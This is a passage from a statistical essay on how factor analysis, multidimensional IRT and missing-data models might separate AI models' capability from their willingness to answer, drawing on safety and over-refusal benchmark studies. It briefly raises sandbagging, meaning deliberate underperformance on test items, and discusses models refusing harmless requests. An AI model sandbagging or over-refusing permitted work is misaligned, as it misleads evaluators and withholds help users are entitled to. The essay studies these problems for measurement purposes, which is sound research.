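Here f₁ and f₂ are the AI model's positions on the two factors, and the loadings λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly each factor affects the benchmark's scores. The loadings of two benchmarks determine how they correlate. If a mathematics benchmark has loadings of 0.9 and 0, and a dangerous chemistry benchmark has loadings of 0.6 and 0.6, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.54. Software searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. The researcher then names each factor based on which benchmarks load heavily on it.

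Multidimensional IRT, or MIRT, applies the same idea to single items marked right or wrong:

P(x = 1) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

The AI model now has two traits, the item has a weight for each, and d is higher for easier items.

Both methods detect only differences between AI models. If every AI model in the sample has a 70% chance of refusing each question about toxins, willingness does not vary between them, so no factor can represent it and the toxin questions look hard. Both methods are also compensatory, like the additive formula, so they can only approximate the effect of outright refusals on a score.

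### Rotating the axes

Suppose a researcher fits the MIRT formula to three kinds of item, all with d = 0, and calls the first trait ability and the second willingness. AI model E has trait values (2, −1), so it looks able but reluctant. AI model F has (1, 2), so it looks less able but very willing.

The researcher could just as well rotate both axes by about 37 degrees. The new first coordinate is 0.8 times the old first plus 0.6 times the old second, and the new second is −0.6 times the old first plus 0.8 times the old second. Model E moves to (1, −2) and model F to (2, 1). The item weights change by the same rule.

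| Item | Original weights | Rotated weights | Chance for E | Chance for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mathematics | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Dangerous chemistry | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Easy but borderline request | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The chances are the same under both sets of axes. For model E on mathematics, the original axes give 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2, and the rotated ones give 0.8 × 1 + (−0.6) × (−2) = 2. But E has the higher value on the first axis before the rotation, and F has the higher value after it. A researcher who calls the first axis "ability" would rank the two models in opposite orders depending on the rotation, and no number of scores could show which order is right. Assuming that the traits are uncorrelated and normally distributed with equal variance doesn't help, because the rotated traits have the same distribution.

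The direction of each axis is also arbitrary. Multiplying every AI model's trait value and every item's weight on an axis by −1 leaves their products unchanged, so a higher value on an axis called "safety" may mean that a model is less safe.

Software resolves the ambiguity with a rule. One popular rule, oblimin, searches for axes on which most loadings are close to zero and allows the factors to be correlated. Another, the echelon constraint, sets some loadings to zero according to the order of the items, for instance by letting the first item load only on the first factor. Either rule can produce a unique answer, but neither is evidence that an axis measures willingness.

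### Anchoring the axes with zero loadings

To give the axes a meaning, the researcher must specify in advance how some items relate to them. If the two factors may be correlated, each axis can be stretched and tilted separately, so a change of axes involves four free numbers, plus a shift of the origin. Setting both means to 0 prevents the shift. Setting both variances to 1 fixes two of the four numbers, and two zero loadings fix the others, provided that there are enough items to estimate the rest of the model. One zero must be on willingness and the other, for a different item, on ability, because a second zero on the same trait would only repeat the first constraint. Requiring each of these two items to load positively on the trait it does measure then fixes the directions of the axes.

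A zero loading is an exclusion restriction, which assumes that a factor has no direct effect on an item. Ordinary arithmetic is a plausible anchor for ability if the problems are hard enough that AI models differ in their success and harmless enough that all of them try equally readily. An anchor for willingness could be a request that every model in the sample could easily fulfill but that some decline, such as copying out a crude sentence or writing a mild insult.

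Either choice can be wrong. Suppose reluctant AI models also cut their reasoning short on arithmetic, so the arithmetic item's true weight on willingness is 0.5, but the researcher sets it to zero. The statistical model fits exactly as well as before, but its ability axis now measures θ₁ + 0.5θ₂. On that axis, before any rescaling, model E gets 1.5 and model F gets 2, so their order reverses. If ability and willingness are actually uncorrelated, the researcher will also report a correlation of 0.45 between them.

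Additional anchors make the assumption partly testable, because the statistical model has to fit the data with all the zeros in place. An arithmetic item that depends more on willingness than the others do would then stand out. But if willingness affects all the arithmetic items in the same proportion as ability does, the test will not detect the effect.

### When ignorance counts as safety

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to separate capability from safety behavior in a large score matrix. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, fitted an MIRT model to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten test safety, but Ai2 did not give the software these labels. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety, and both reappeared each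 time Ai2 reran it from scratch. The table shows how six of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
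| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking or withholding dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

In the last column, HarmBench and five similar benchmarks correlate with the safety dimension at −0.84 to −0.91, although Ai2 writes that strong performance on such benchmarks "tracked with safety". Ai2 doesn't explain the minus signs in its announcement. It appears to score the benchmarks so that higher is better, which would mean that the axis is reversed and AI models with high values on it are less safe. The −0.41 for MATH would then mean that AI models that are good at mathematics tend to be slightly safer.

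WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Ai2's scoring gives credit for failing to provide the dangerous answer, so both ignorance and refusal raise the score. Under the product formula, an AI model's safety score is 1 − w × p, ignoring lucky guesses. A model that knows 80% of the answers and declines half of the questions therefore gets 60%, the same score as a model that knows 40% of the answers and declines nothing.

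Ai2's correlations suggest that, among these 100 AI models, a high safety score on WMDP mostly indicates ignorance rather than refusal. WMDP safety scores have a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. Their correlation with the safety axis is small, statistically insignificant and opposite in sign to HarmBench's, whereas the two benchmarks should correlate similarly with that axis if refusals caused most of the differences in WMDP scores. The same problem affects *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, which scores 29 AI models on the biology part of WMDP and counts correct answers as unsafe. The AI model with the highest "latent safety ability" on that test may just know the least biology.

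BBQ has the reverse problem, since misunderstanding a question can look like prejudice. One question concerns a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. To answer it without relying on a stereotype about age, an AI model has to keep track of who did what. That probably explains why BBQ scores correlate at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with the safety axis.

Ai2 also found that one part of HarmBench fits poorly with the rest. Most of the benchmark consists of requests such as writing a phishing email, but 100 of its 400 items ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. These items lean towards the reasoning dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely whether the HarmBench score measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. It used the public results of 81 AI models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run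 at Stanford, where two language models grade each response. A response counted as a pass only if both graders gave it a perfect safety score.

Stewart and colleagues fitted several statistical models to 80% of the cells in the score matrix and compared how well they predicted the other 20%. They measured this with log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the statistical model assigned to the actual result. The last column of the table converts log-loss back into a probability, the geometric mean of the q values.

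| Statistical model | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, 2PL plus a guessing floor | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two dimensions, no labels | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three factors, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven factors, by type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

In the three-factor model, direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright requests each load on their own factor and have zero loadings on the others. These zeros fix the axes by type of request, so no factor is defined as willingness or ability.

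Much of the drop from 0.470 to 0.258 is probably due to a bad fit of the one-dimensional 2PL. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so the best-fitting 2PL must match the training data at least as well. Yet the 2PL's AIC, which adds a penalty of 2 per parameter to the misfit on the training data, is 25,806, against 17,158 for Rasch. The 2PL's 398 extra parameters account for only 796 of that gap, and the rest comes from a worse fit. The estimation procedure therefore seems to have missed the best 2PL by a wide margin, despite twenty random starting points. Stewart and colleagues treat 0.322 as the strongest one-dimensional result, and the three-factor model still beats it in all five random splits they tried.

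Copyright accounts for a large part of the remaining gap. When the researchers removed the copyright items, one dimension gave 0.293 and two gave 0.278. The direct and contextual factors correlate at 0.785 with each other, but only at 0.451 and 0.603 with the copyright factor. Stewart and colleagues suggest that this is because reproducing a song's lyrics depends mostly on having memorized them. An AI model that doesn't know the lyrics can pass the item without refusing, just as it can on WMDP. If they are right, the clearest split within HarmBench is between items that models pass by refusing and items they can pass by not knowing the material.

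### A trade-off between two kinds of refusal

Benchmarks that reward opposite behavior provide better evidence of a trait that resembles willingness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give a 1 when an AI model refuses a harmful request, while OR-Bench-Hard gives a 1 when it answers a request that looks harmful but isn't. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted a separate 2PL model to each of eight safety benchmarks and compared the trait estimates of the 134 AI models that had a valid score on every item. The estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with those from OR-Bench-Hard.

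A shared ability would have the opposite effect. An AI model that is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones should do well on both kinds of test, so differences in discernment push the correlation up. Differences in general strictness push it down, since a strict AI model passes the harmful requests and fails the harmless ones. Suppose that strictness s and discernment k are independent, that the first kind of score is k + s and that the second is k − s. The correlation between the two scores is then

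(Var k − Var s) / (Var k + Var s)

A correlation of −0.67 implies that the variance of strictness is five times that of discernment, and one of −0.77 implies almost eight times. These ratios ignore measurement error and assume both traits count equally on both benchmarks, so they are only illustrative. But under the same assumptions of independence and equal weight, strictness must vary more than discernment, because measurement error can't turn a positive correlation negative.

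The negative correlation also affects how researchers should combine benchmarks. The study used 25 items, chosen adaptively for each AI model, to estimate the average of the three benchmarks. With the original scoring, the rank correlation between the short test and the full average was 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores first raised it to 0.96, because the benchmarks no longer partly cancelled out in the average.

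The study ran a factor analysis on the eight sets of trait estimates, with an oblimin rotation. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Evidence for the third factor is mixed. Parallel analysis, a standard check, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The version matched to the researchers' method keeps three factors, but another version keeps two. When the researchers fitted MIRT directly to the items, the two-dimensional model also had the best BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters heavily. They conclude that at least two dimensions are robust and use the third to describe additional structure.

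Refusal strictness is close to willingness in one sense, since an AI model low on this factor is more likely to comply with a request that looks risky. But none of the eight benchmarks is an ordinary test of knowledge or skill, so the study can't show how much strictness lowers an AI model's score on a chemistry exam, for example, or whether strictness is related to how hard the model tries when a request looks harmless.

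Some evidence also suggests that the trait depends on the prompts. WildJailbreak, one of the benchmarks in BenchMIRT, contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for excessive refusal. Ai2 found that the harmless prompts lean towards general reasoning, whereas they should load on the safety axis in the opposite direction to the harmful ones if a single strictness trait governed responses to both kinds of prompt. In that sample, answering a harmless prompt that resembles an attack may have depended more on understanding it than on a general readiness to comply.

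### Developers, graders and answer keys

A researcher who finds a factor still has to work out what causes it, and the AI models' developers are an obvious candidate. A well-known example is *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. It used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave positive weights to every benchmark that Epoch AI listed for it. Epoch AI interpreted this component as general capability.

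The second component was borderline significant compared with random data. Benchmarks of long tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), had positive weights, while VideoMME, a video benchmark (−0.35), and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26) had negative weights. The analyst first described the component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognized this pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

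The second component could also be interpreted as persistence, a form of willingness, because an AI model that gives up early will do badly on long computer tasks. Epoch AI attributes the component to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and so treats it as a sign of what a developer chose to train. The scores are consistent with both interpretations. The method may also have exaggerated the similarity between AI models in the same family. Many AI models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar AI models, which could often be from the same family. General reluctance would not appear in the second component, because it would lower an AI model's value on the first.

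Differences between developers can produce a factor even when the traits are unrelated among each developer's models. Suppose half of the AI models in a sample come from a developer whose models average 1 on both mathematics and refusal, and the other half from one whose models average −1 on both. Within each half, the two scores are independent and each has a variance of 1. Across the whole sample, each score has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so they correlate at 0.5. A factor analysis would place mathematics and refusal on a shared dimension, although their correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two developers.

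Stewart and colleagues tested for developer effects on HarmBench by comparing 21 AI models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They grouped the AI models by estimated tendency to refuse, then checked whether one company's models passed particular items more often than the other's within the same group. With a single scale for the whole benchmark, they found such differences on 13 of the 398 items. When they matched the AI models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still showed a difference. This suggests that most of the apparent differences arose because the single scale mixed several behaviors. But the researchers caution that the narrower scales may also have absorbed real differences between the companies, since they estimated those scales from the same items.

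Grading can produce factors too. The three factors in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* line up with the type of grader almost perfectly:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity score, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

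The benchmarks' subjects predict this grouping less well. HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench all test whether an AI model refuses harmful requests, yet neither of the latter two is in HarmBench's group. With only eight benchmarks, the pattern could be a coincidence. But a grader that looks for fixed phrases will consistently miss refusals in unusual words, and this alone would make AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate. Regrading all the responses with one grader would show whether the third factor still appears. According to the paper, its factor names summarize loading patterns and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

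The refusal trade-off is harder to explain in this way. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard both use a language model as grader, but they reward opposite responses. A grader that labeled too many responses as refusals could still produce a negative correlation if it misjudged some AI models much more often than others, for example because of their writing style. It would have to do so on a large scale to explain a correlation of −0.7.

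On multiple-choice tests, the answer key can have a similar effect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that a factor analysis of items can expose unintended influences, including formatting artifacts, uneven distributions of correct answers and contamination. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found a clear case in BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. They placed 1,348 language models and 5,761 items on a two-dimensional map where, after allowing for a language model's overall level and the items' difficulty, it is more likely to succeed on the items near it. Rotating or reflecting this map doesn't change its predictions either, so the researchers interpret distances and leave out the axes.

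On the map, the 145 items of a navigation task whose correct answer was "No" formed one cluster, and the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes" formed a separate one. The AI models evidently differed in how readily they gave each answer. In another task, two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model got 109 and 113 of 250 items right. One version scored about 30 percentage points higher than the other when the correct answer was A, but about 35 points lower when it was C.

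Such preferences can have a large effect on rankings. Luo and colleagues estimated how much they raised or lowered each AI model's score, then recalculated the scores without that effect. Two AI models whose totals had differed by 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. Like willingness, a preference for "No" systematically affects scores and varies between AI models, but an AI model that answers "No" too often may still be trying on every item.

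A researcher therefore needs evidence from outside the scores before calling a factor willingness. The factor should predict which transcripts contain refusals or other non-answers, and an AI model's value on it should change with incentives that don't affect ability. It should also vary between AI models from the same developer and still appear when a different grader scores the answers. None of the factors above has passed all of these tests. Refusal strictness comes closest, mainly because it links refusals of harmful requests to refusals of harmless ones.

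### Few and related models

Factor models estimate at least one weight for every item, so they need many test takers. Human datasets often have thousands, but the six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* have results from only 29 to 82 AI models each, and one of these benchmarks has 11,435 items.

This shortage of AI models harms the discrimination estimates most. Suppose that the ten strongest AI models in a small sample pass an item and all the others fail it. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With few AI models, some items will split the sample this neatly by chance, and a researcher who selects the most discriminating items will pick many of them.

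*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured how much items' estimated discrimination shrinks in a new sample of AI models. It divided its models into two random halves, fitted a 2PL to each, and compared the estimates for the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With regularization, which adds assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards more typical values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

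*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a similar remedy on a benchmark of logical proofs and reports that it makes the estimates much more stable but does not quite remove the underlying problem. Adding dimensions worsens the problem. The safety study's unrestricted MIRT fit had up to about 25,000 parameters to estimate from 134 AI models, which is one reason its main results come from the simpler approach of fitting each benchmark separately.

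The choice of software also matters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated score matrices based on six widely used language-model benchmarks and tested whether four estimation methods could recover the known parameters under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods sometimes became too slow to use on large benchmarks. The methods designed for large benchmarks kept working, but they could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed, as can happen in real samples because they often contain clusters of weak and strong models. Stewart and colleagues used one of the four methods, variational inference, with 81 AI models, so the poor fit of their one-dimensional 2PL may be an instance of this problem.

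The number of AI models alone therefore can't show whether a sample is large enough. A researcher can run a simulation like the one by Jiang and colleagues, using the planned number of AI models and a realistic spread of abilities, to see whether the software recovers the loadings. They can also refit the model to separate halves of the sample, start the software from different random values, and test predictions on held-out responses. Held-out prediction is the least informative check on willingness because the model predicts equally well when its axes are rotated.

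The AI models in a sample are also related to one another. Of the 192 in the safety study, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 from Mistral. Some are successive versions of the same system, and two of the services the researchers retested appeared to run identical weights. Each model adds less information when it resembles others in the sample. If 100 models came from ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within families, they would give an average about as precise as one from 18 independent models (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

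Land and Bikel reduced the problem by choosing 114 AI models so that no two had right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. This removes near-duplicates, but it may also remove unrelated AI models that are equally good, because these tend to solve the same items. It also doesn't ensure that the remaining AI models are independent, since the most similar pair correlated at 0.78.

Release dates create another kind of dependence. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks with few results spread over a long period correlate more strongly, because AI models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its comparison of benchmarks includes pairs with as few as five AI models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five AI models have a rank correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time, so a large table of such pairs will contain some strong correlations by chance.

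The refusal trade-off is strong enough to remain clear even if similarities within model families greatly reduce the information in the sample. With 134 independent AI models, a correlation of −0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.78 to −0.60. If the models were only as informative as 24 independent ones, the interval would widen to between −0.86 and −0.41. The third factor is much less secure, since it adds only 8 percentage points of explained variance and fails two of the researchers' own criteria.

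## Models that treat declining to answer as its own outcome

A grader who reads the responses can usually tell non-answers from wrong answers and record correct, wrong and non-answer as separate outcomes, instead of scoring the last two as 0.

Suppose an AI model takes a benchmark of 100 items, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 30. Let u be the proportion of those 30 items that it would have got right if it had tried them. Its average ability over the whole benchmark is then

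ability = 0.50 + 0.30u

Counting non-answers as wrong gives an accuracy of 50%, which equals the AI model's ability only if u = 0. Leaving them out gives 50/70, or 71%, which equals its ability over the whole benchmark only if it would also have got 71% of the unanswered items right. Without an assumption about u, ability could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The width of this range is the non-answer rate, so adding more items of the same kind won't narrow it.

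The 50% figure is still the right one for a user who wants to know how often the AI model answers correctly, since it estimates the product w × p from the success-only data. The range of 50% to 80% assumes that the AI model tried on the 20 items it got wrong. If it was sandbagging on all of them, its ability could be as high as 100%.

Evidence from factual questions suggests that 71% is usually too high. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five language models answered the same short factual questions under system prompts that varied their caution. (The paper uses "refusal" for any non-answer, including "I don't know".) In its most cautious run, each model answered a smaller share of all questions correctly than in its least cautious run, but a larger share of the questions it attempted. If the prompts didn't change the quality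 of the answers, the models must have been worse at the extra questions they declined when cautious. Pan and colleagues also computed the harmonic mean of the two accuracy figures, which is 59% in the example. It fell in all five models as caution increased, so combining the figures doesn't remove the effect of caution.

A researcher can use this evidence without assuming an exact value for u. If the AI model would do no better on the items it declined than on those it answered, then u is at most 0.71 and the model's ability is between 50% and 71%. This assumption is reasonable when the model declines because it is unsure, but much less reasonable for refusals, since a dangerous question can also be easy.

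### A tree with two steps

Psychometricians face a similar problem when people skip test questions. *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)* notes that most international studies count omitted responses as either wrong or missing. *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models* (Holman and Glas, 2005) instead proposes a model with one latent trait for ability and another for the tendency to leave items unanswered, and demonstrates it on a medical disability scale.

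De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, present such models as trees in which every fork has its own latent trait and its own item parameters. For a benchmark, the first fork is whether the AI model answers, and the second is whether an answer is right. Let ω be the AI model's readiness to answer and h the item's tendency to put AI models off answering, with θ and b for ability and difficulty as before. With equal discriminations, the probabilities are

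P(non-answer) = 1 − σ(ω − h)

P(wrong) = σ(ω − h) × [1 − σ(θ − b)]

P(correct) = σ(ω − h) × σ(θ − b)

Suppose that half of the items in the example are easy and half are hard, judging by other AI models' results. Let h = −1.10 and b = −1.24 for the easy items, and h = 1.10 and b = 1.24 for the hard ones. The expected results for an AI model with ω = 1.10 and θ = 0.84 then match those in the example exactly.

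| | 50 easy items | 50 hard items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering | 0.90 | 0.50 | |
| Chance that an answer is right | 0.89 | 0.40 | |
| Correct | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Non-answers | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Before fitting the tree, the software splits every response into two entries. A correct answer becomes (1, 1), a wrong answer becomes (1, 0), and a non-answer becomes (0, missing). A non-answer therefore affects the estimate of ω directly, but affects the estimate of θ only through the correlation between the two traits.

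The researcher estimates this correlation across all the AI models in the sample. De Boeck and Partchev set it to 0.5 in a simulated example of an ability test, so that more able test takers skip fewer items. In the disability data, by contrast, the more able patients were more inclined to boost their rating by not responding.

Researchers can also use the tree to test whether a second trait is needed. De Boeck and Partchev did this with a questionnaire in which 316 people answered "no", "perhaps" or "yes" to 24 items about verbal aggression. A version with two traits fitted clearly better than one with a single trait for both forks (AIC 12,378 against 12,778), and the two traits correlated at only 0.39. This suggests that "perhaps" was not just a weaker "yes". On a benchmark, the same test would show whether non-answers are just another sign of low ability.

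Each trait now has its own kind of data, which removes the rotation problem of ordinary factor models. But it is still unclear whether ω should count as willingness. A researcher could define willingness as ω itself or as the part of ω that ability doesn't predict. Both definitions fit the data equally well, but they can rank AI models in opposite orders. Suppose both traits have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5. One AI model has θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, and another has θ = −1 and ω = 0.2. The first ranks higher under the first definition because its ω is higher. The second ranks higher under the second definition because its ω is 0.7 above the predicted value of −0.5, while the first model's ω equals its predicted value.

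### Filling in the unanswered items

The fitted tree predicts the AI model's chance of success on each item it declined. Other AI models' answers determine how difficult each item is, and the AI model's own answers determine θ. In the example, the predicted chance is 0.89 on each of the 5 unanswered easy items and 0.40 on each of the 25 hard ones. That adds about 14 correct answers to the 50 observed, for an estimated ability of 64%. This is lower than the 71% on attempted items because the AI model declined mostly hard items.

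This calculation requires local independence between the two forks, which means that, given the traits and the item parameters, whether the AI model answers is unrelated to whether it would have been right. The model must therefore have been able to get 40% of the 25 hard items it declined right, the same rate as on the 25 it answered.

An AI model will violate this assumption if it tends to decline items it would get wrong. Suppose it can correctly answer only 10 of the 50 hard items. It answers those 10, guesses wrongly on 15 and declines the other 25. Its ability on hard items is then 20%, but the tree estimates 40%. A single θ can't represent an AI model's ability to give the boiling point of one compound but not that of another, equally obscure one.

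Other AI models can cause the same error by distorting the difficulty estimates. Suppose 20 of 100 AI models know the answer to an obscure question, and only those 20 respond. The question will look easy because every model that answered it was right. The tree can account for the 20 being more able in general, but not for their happening to know this particular fact.

Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, measured how much such violations matter. They simulated 3,000 test takers answering 32 items, removed 30% of the answers in three ways, and compared three methods of estimating average ability. The table shows each method's error on a scale where ability has a standard deviation of 1.

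| Answers removed | Count as wrong | Leave out | Model omissions as a second trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of all answers, at random | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 45% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones | −0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 60% of wrong answers and no right ones | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The last row closely matches the example. An average test taker in that simulation would get half the items right and omit 60% of the others, which makes 50 correct, 20 wrong and 30 non-answers out of 100. The model with a second trait overestimates average ability by almost one standard deviation. Its estimated correlation of −0.92 between ability and the tendency to omit shows that the two are dependent, but modeling this dependence barely corrects the overestimate.

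Its estimates are so close to those from leaving out the non-answers because the second trait has little effect on the estimate of θ once a test taker has answered many items. Suppose the AI model in the example is one standard deviation below average in readiness to answer, and the two traits correlate at 0.5. Before seeing any answers, the researcher would expect its θ to be half a standard deviation below average. After 70 graded answers, this expectation lowers the estimate of θ by less than 0.1. The correlation matters more when an AI model has answered only a few items.

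When Pohl and Becker generated omissions from the two-trait model, its estimates were almost exactly right. Leaving out the omissions then gave an error of 0.04, while counting them as wrong gave an error of −0.93. The two-trait model is therefore a good choice when some test takers are generally more reluctant to answer than others, but it can't correct for test takers who decide whether to skip an item by checking whether they know the answer.

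### Political statements

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage model of this kind to study political bias in language models. They wrote 105 statements about social and economic policy in the United States and asked six language models to respond to each one 105 times. The six were GPT-3.5, a small Llama model from Meta, and four versions of these two that the researchers had fine-tuned on liberal or conservative material. Another language model, Mistral-Small, sorted each response into one of four degrees of agreement or marked it as a non-answer.

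The first stage is a 2PL model for whether a response is a non-answer. The second stage uses only the remaining responses. It fits a generalized partial credit model, which extends the 2PL to ordered categories, and places each language model on a scale from left to right. Each stage has its own θ. The average non-answer rates differ enormously:

| Base model | Unmodified | Liberal version | Conservative version |
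|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

The paper's formula for the first stage contains an error. It gives the probability of a non-answer as

exp(α(θ − β)) / [1 − exp(α(θ − β))]

where α is the item's discrimination and β its difficulty. With α = 1 and θ one unit above β, this equals −1.58, which can't be a probability. When θ = β, it divides by zero. The denominator should be 1 + exp(α(θ − β)), which gives 0.73 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The formula for the second stage has the same wrong sign. Both are probably misprints, because the researchers fitted their models with mirt, a standard software package for IRT.

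In the second stage, the unmodified language models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf language models mostly avoid political positions and are less biased than earlier studies claimed. Their data support the claim about avoidance much better than the claim about bias, because GPT-3.5 answered only about 8 of the 105 statements in an average run, and its answers to the rest could lean strongly in one direction if it were made to give them.

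The sample also includes only six language models, four of which the researchers had trained to take sides. The 630 responses to each statement come from repeated runs of these six, so the item parameters mainly describe which statements separate them and might differ in a broader sample.

The study separates avoidance from opinion but not from ability. None of the statements has a correct answer, so the second θ describes a position rather than a skill. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-3.5's non-answer rate from 93% to less than 2%, so the original rate is unlikely to have come from an inability to state an opinion.

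### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the missing answers

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the recorded data. An AI model that declines mainly the items it would get wrong produces such data. If the chance that a value is missing depends only on recorded data, such as an item's difficulty group, the data are "missing at random".

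Comparing how well the two kinds of model fit the observed data can't, in general, show whether missingness depends on the unseen values. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that every fitted model with that dependence has a counterpart without it that fits the observed data exactly as well.

The proof splits the fitted model into two factors:

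P(seen, unseen, pattern) = P(seen, pattern) × P(unseen | seen, pattern)

A model of data with missing values can be written as P(seen, pattern) × P(unseen | seen, pattern), where "pattern" means which values are missing. The data can test only the first factor, because nobody observes the unseen values. Such a model has a counterpart that keeps the first factor and replaces the second with P(unseen | seen), which doesn't depend on the pattern. Both versions of the second factor sum to 1 over all possible unseen values, so the two models assign the same probability to the observed data.

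The 50 hard items in the example produced 10 correct answers, 15 wrong answers and 25 non-answers. The table compares three quite different explanations that fit these counts equally well.

| Explanation | Declines among items it would get right | Declines among items it would get wrong | Ability on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| It declines only what it would get wrong | 0 of 10 | 25 of 40 | 20% |
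| It declines regardless of whether it would be right | 10 of 20 | 15 of 30 | 40% |
| It declines only what it would get right | 25 of 35 | 0 of 15 | 70% |

All three explanations predict exactly 10 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 25 non-answers. The second assumes the non-answers are "missing at random", so it fills them in using the same proportions as the answers, with 10 right and 15 wrong. Applying the three explanations to the easy items as well gives an overall ability of 50%, 64% or 80%.

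The theorem also covers models in which a shared latent trait affects both the answers and the missingness, so it applies to IRT trees. A researcher can still test for dependence within one chosen family of models, but the result depends on that family being correct. Pohl and Becker demonstrated the problem with two simulated datasets. They created one by removing only wrong answers and generated the other from the two-trait model, then fitted the two-trait model to both. None of the fit measures they examined distinguished the two mechanisms, even though the model's estimates were badly biased in the first case and correct in the second.

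Information from outside the dataset can sometimes show which estimate is right. Molenberghs and colleagues analyzed a survey conducted a month before Slovenians voted on independence from Yugoslavia. Many respondents said "don't know" when asked whether they favored independence or would attend the vote. Depending on these people's true answers, between 69% and 90% of all respondents would attend and vote yes. An earlier model, in which saying "don't know" depended on the hidden opinion, had estimated 78%. Molenberghs and colleagues also fitted four models that reproduced the observed data perfectly but gave very different estimates of the hidden answers. All four had the same "missing at random" counterpart, which estimated 89%. The figure in the actual vote was 88.5%.

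Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using "missing at random" as the main assumption. It worked well for undecided voters, but whether it works for language models depends on why they decline to answer. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it often fails for factual questions, because the models tended to decline questions they were worse at. Running a language model again with instructions to answer everything would supply the missing answers, as the Slovenian vote did for undecided voters.

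### Different reasons for the same non-answer

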